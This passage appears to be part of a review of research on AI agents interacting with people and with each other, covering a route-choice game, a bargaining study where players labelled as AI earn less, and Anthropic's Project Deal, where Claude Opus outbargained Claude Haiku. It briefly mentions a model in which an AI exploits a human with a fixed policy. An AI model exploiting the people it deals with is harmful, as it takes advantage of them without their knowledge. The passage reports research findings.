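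If 15 agents use one road and five people use the other, any one agent could cut its journey from 80 minutes to 44 by switching while the others stay put. The agents saw their own recent travel times but seldom switched, and the people adapted to them. The roles are reversed in Harris and Suo's model, where the AI exploits a human whose policy is fixed.

The AI players in the mixed groups were copies of a small model with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In groups made up only of agents, turning on this model's reasoning reduced the crowding. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning. So a newer model that reasons before acting will not necessarily adapt better to those around it.

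People may also treat a player worse just because they believe it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) asked groups of three to divide 12 points, with any two players able to make a deal. All 2,234 participants were people, but some were presented to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round. They received lower opening offers, took part in fewer deals and got less from the deals they joined. Describing the AI as acting for a human made no clear difference.

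The experiment suggests that a person could lose money by sending an AI to bargain for them, though it does not show how a real AI would bargain. How much a representative gets also depends on how capable it is. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This tests unequal skill more directly than Borah's game, where the same model played the king and the peasants.

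For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

Even among volunteers trading with colleagues, the stronger model, Opus, gained an advantage over the weaker one, Haiku, without being told to exploit it. The people who lost out did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of their deals at an average of 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A market between strangers or companies might be harsher.
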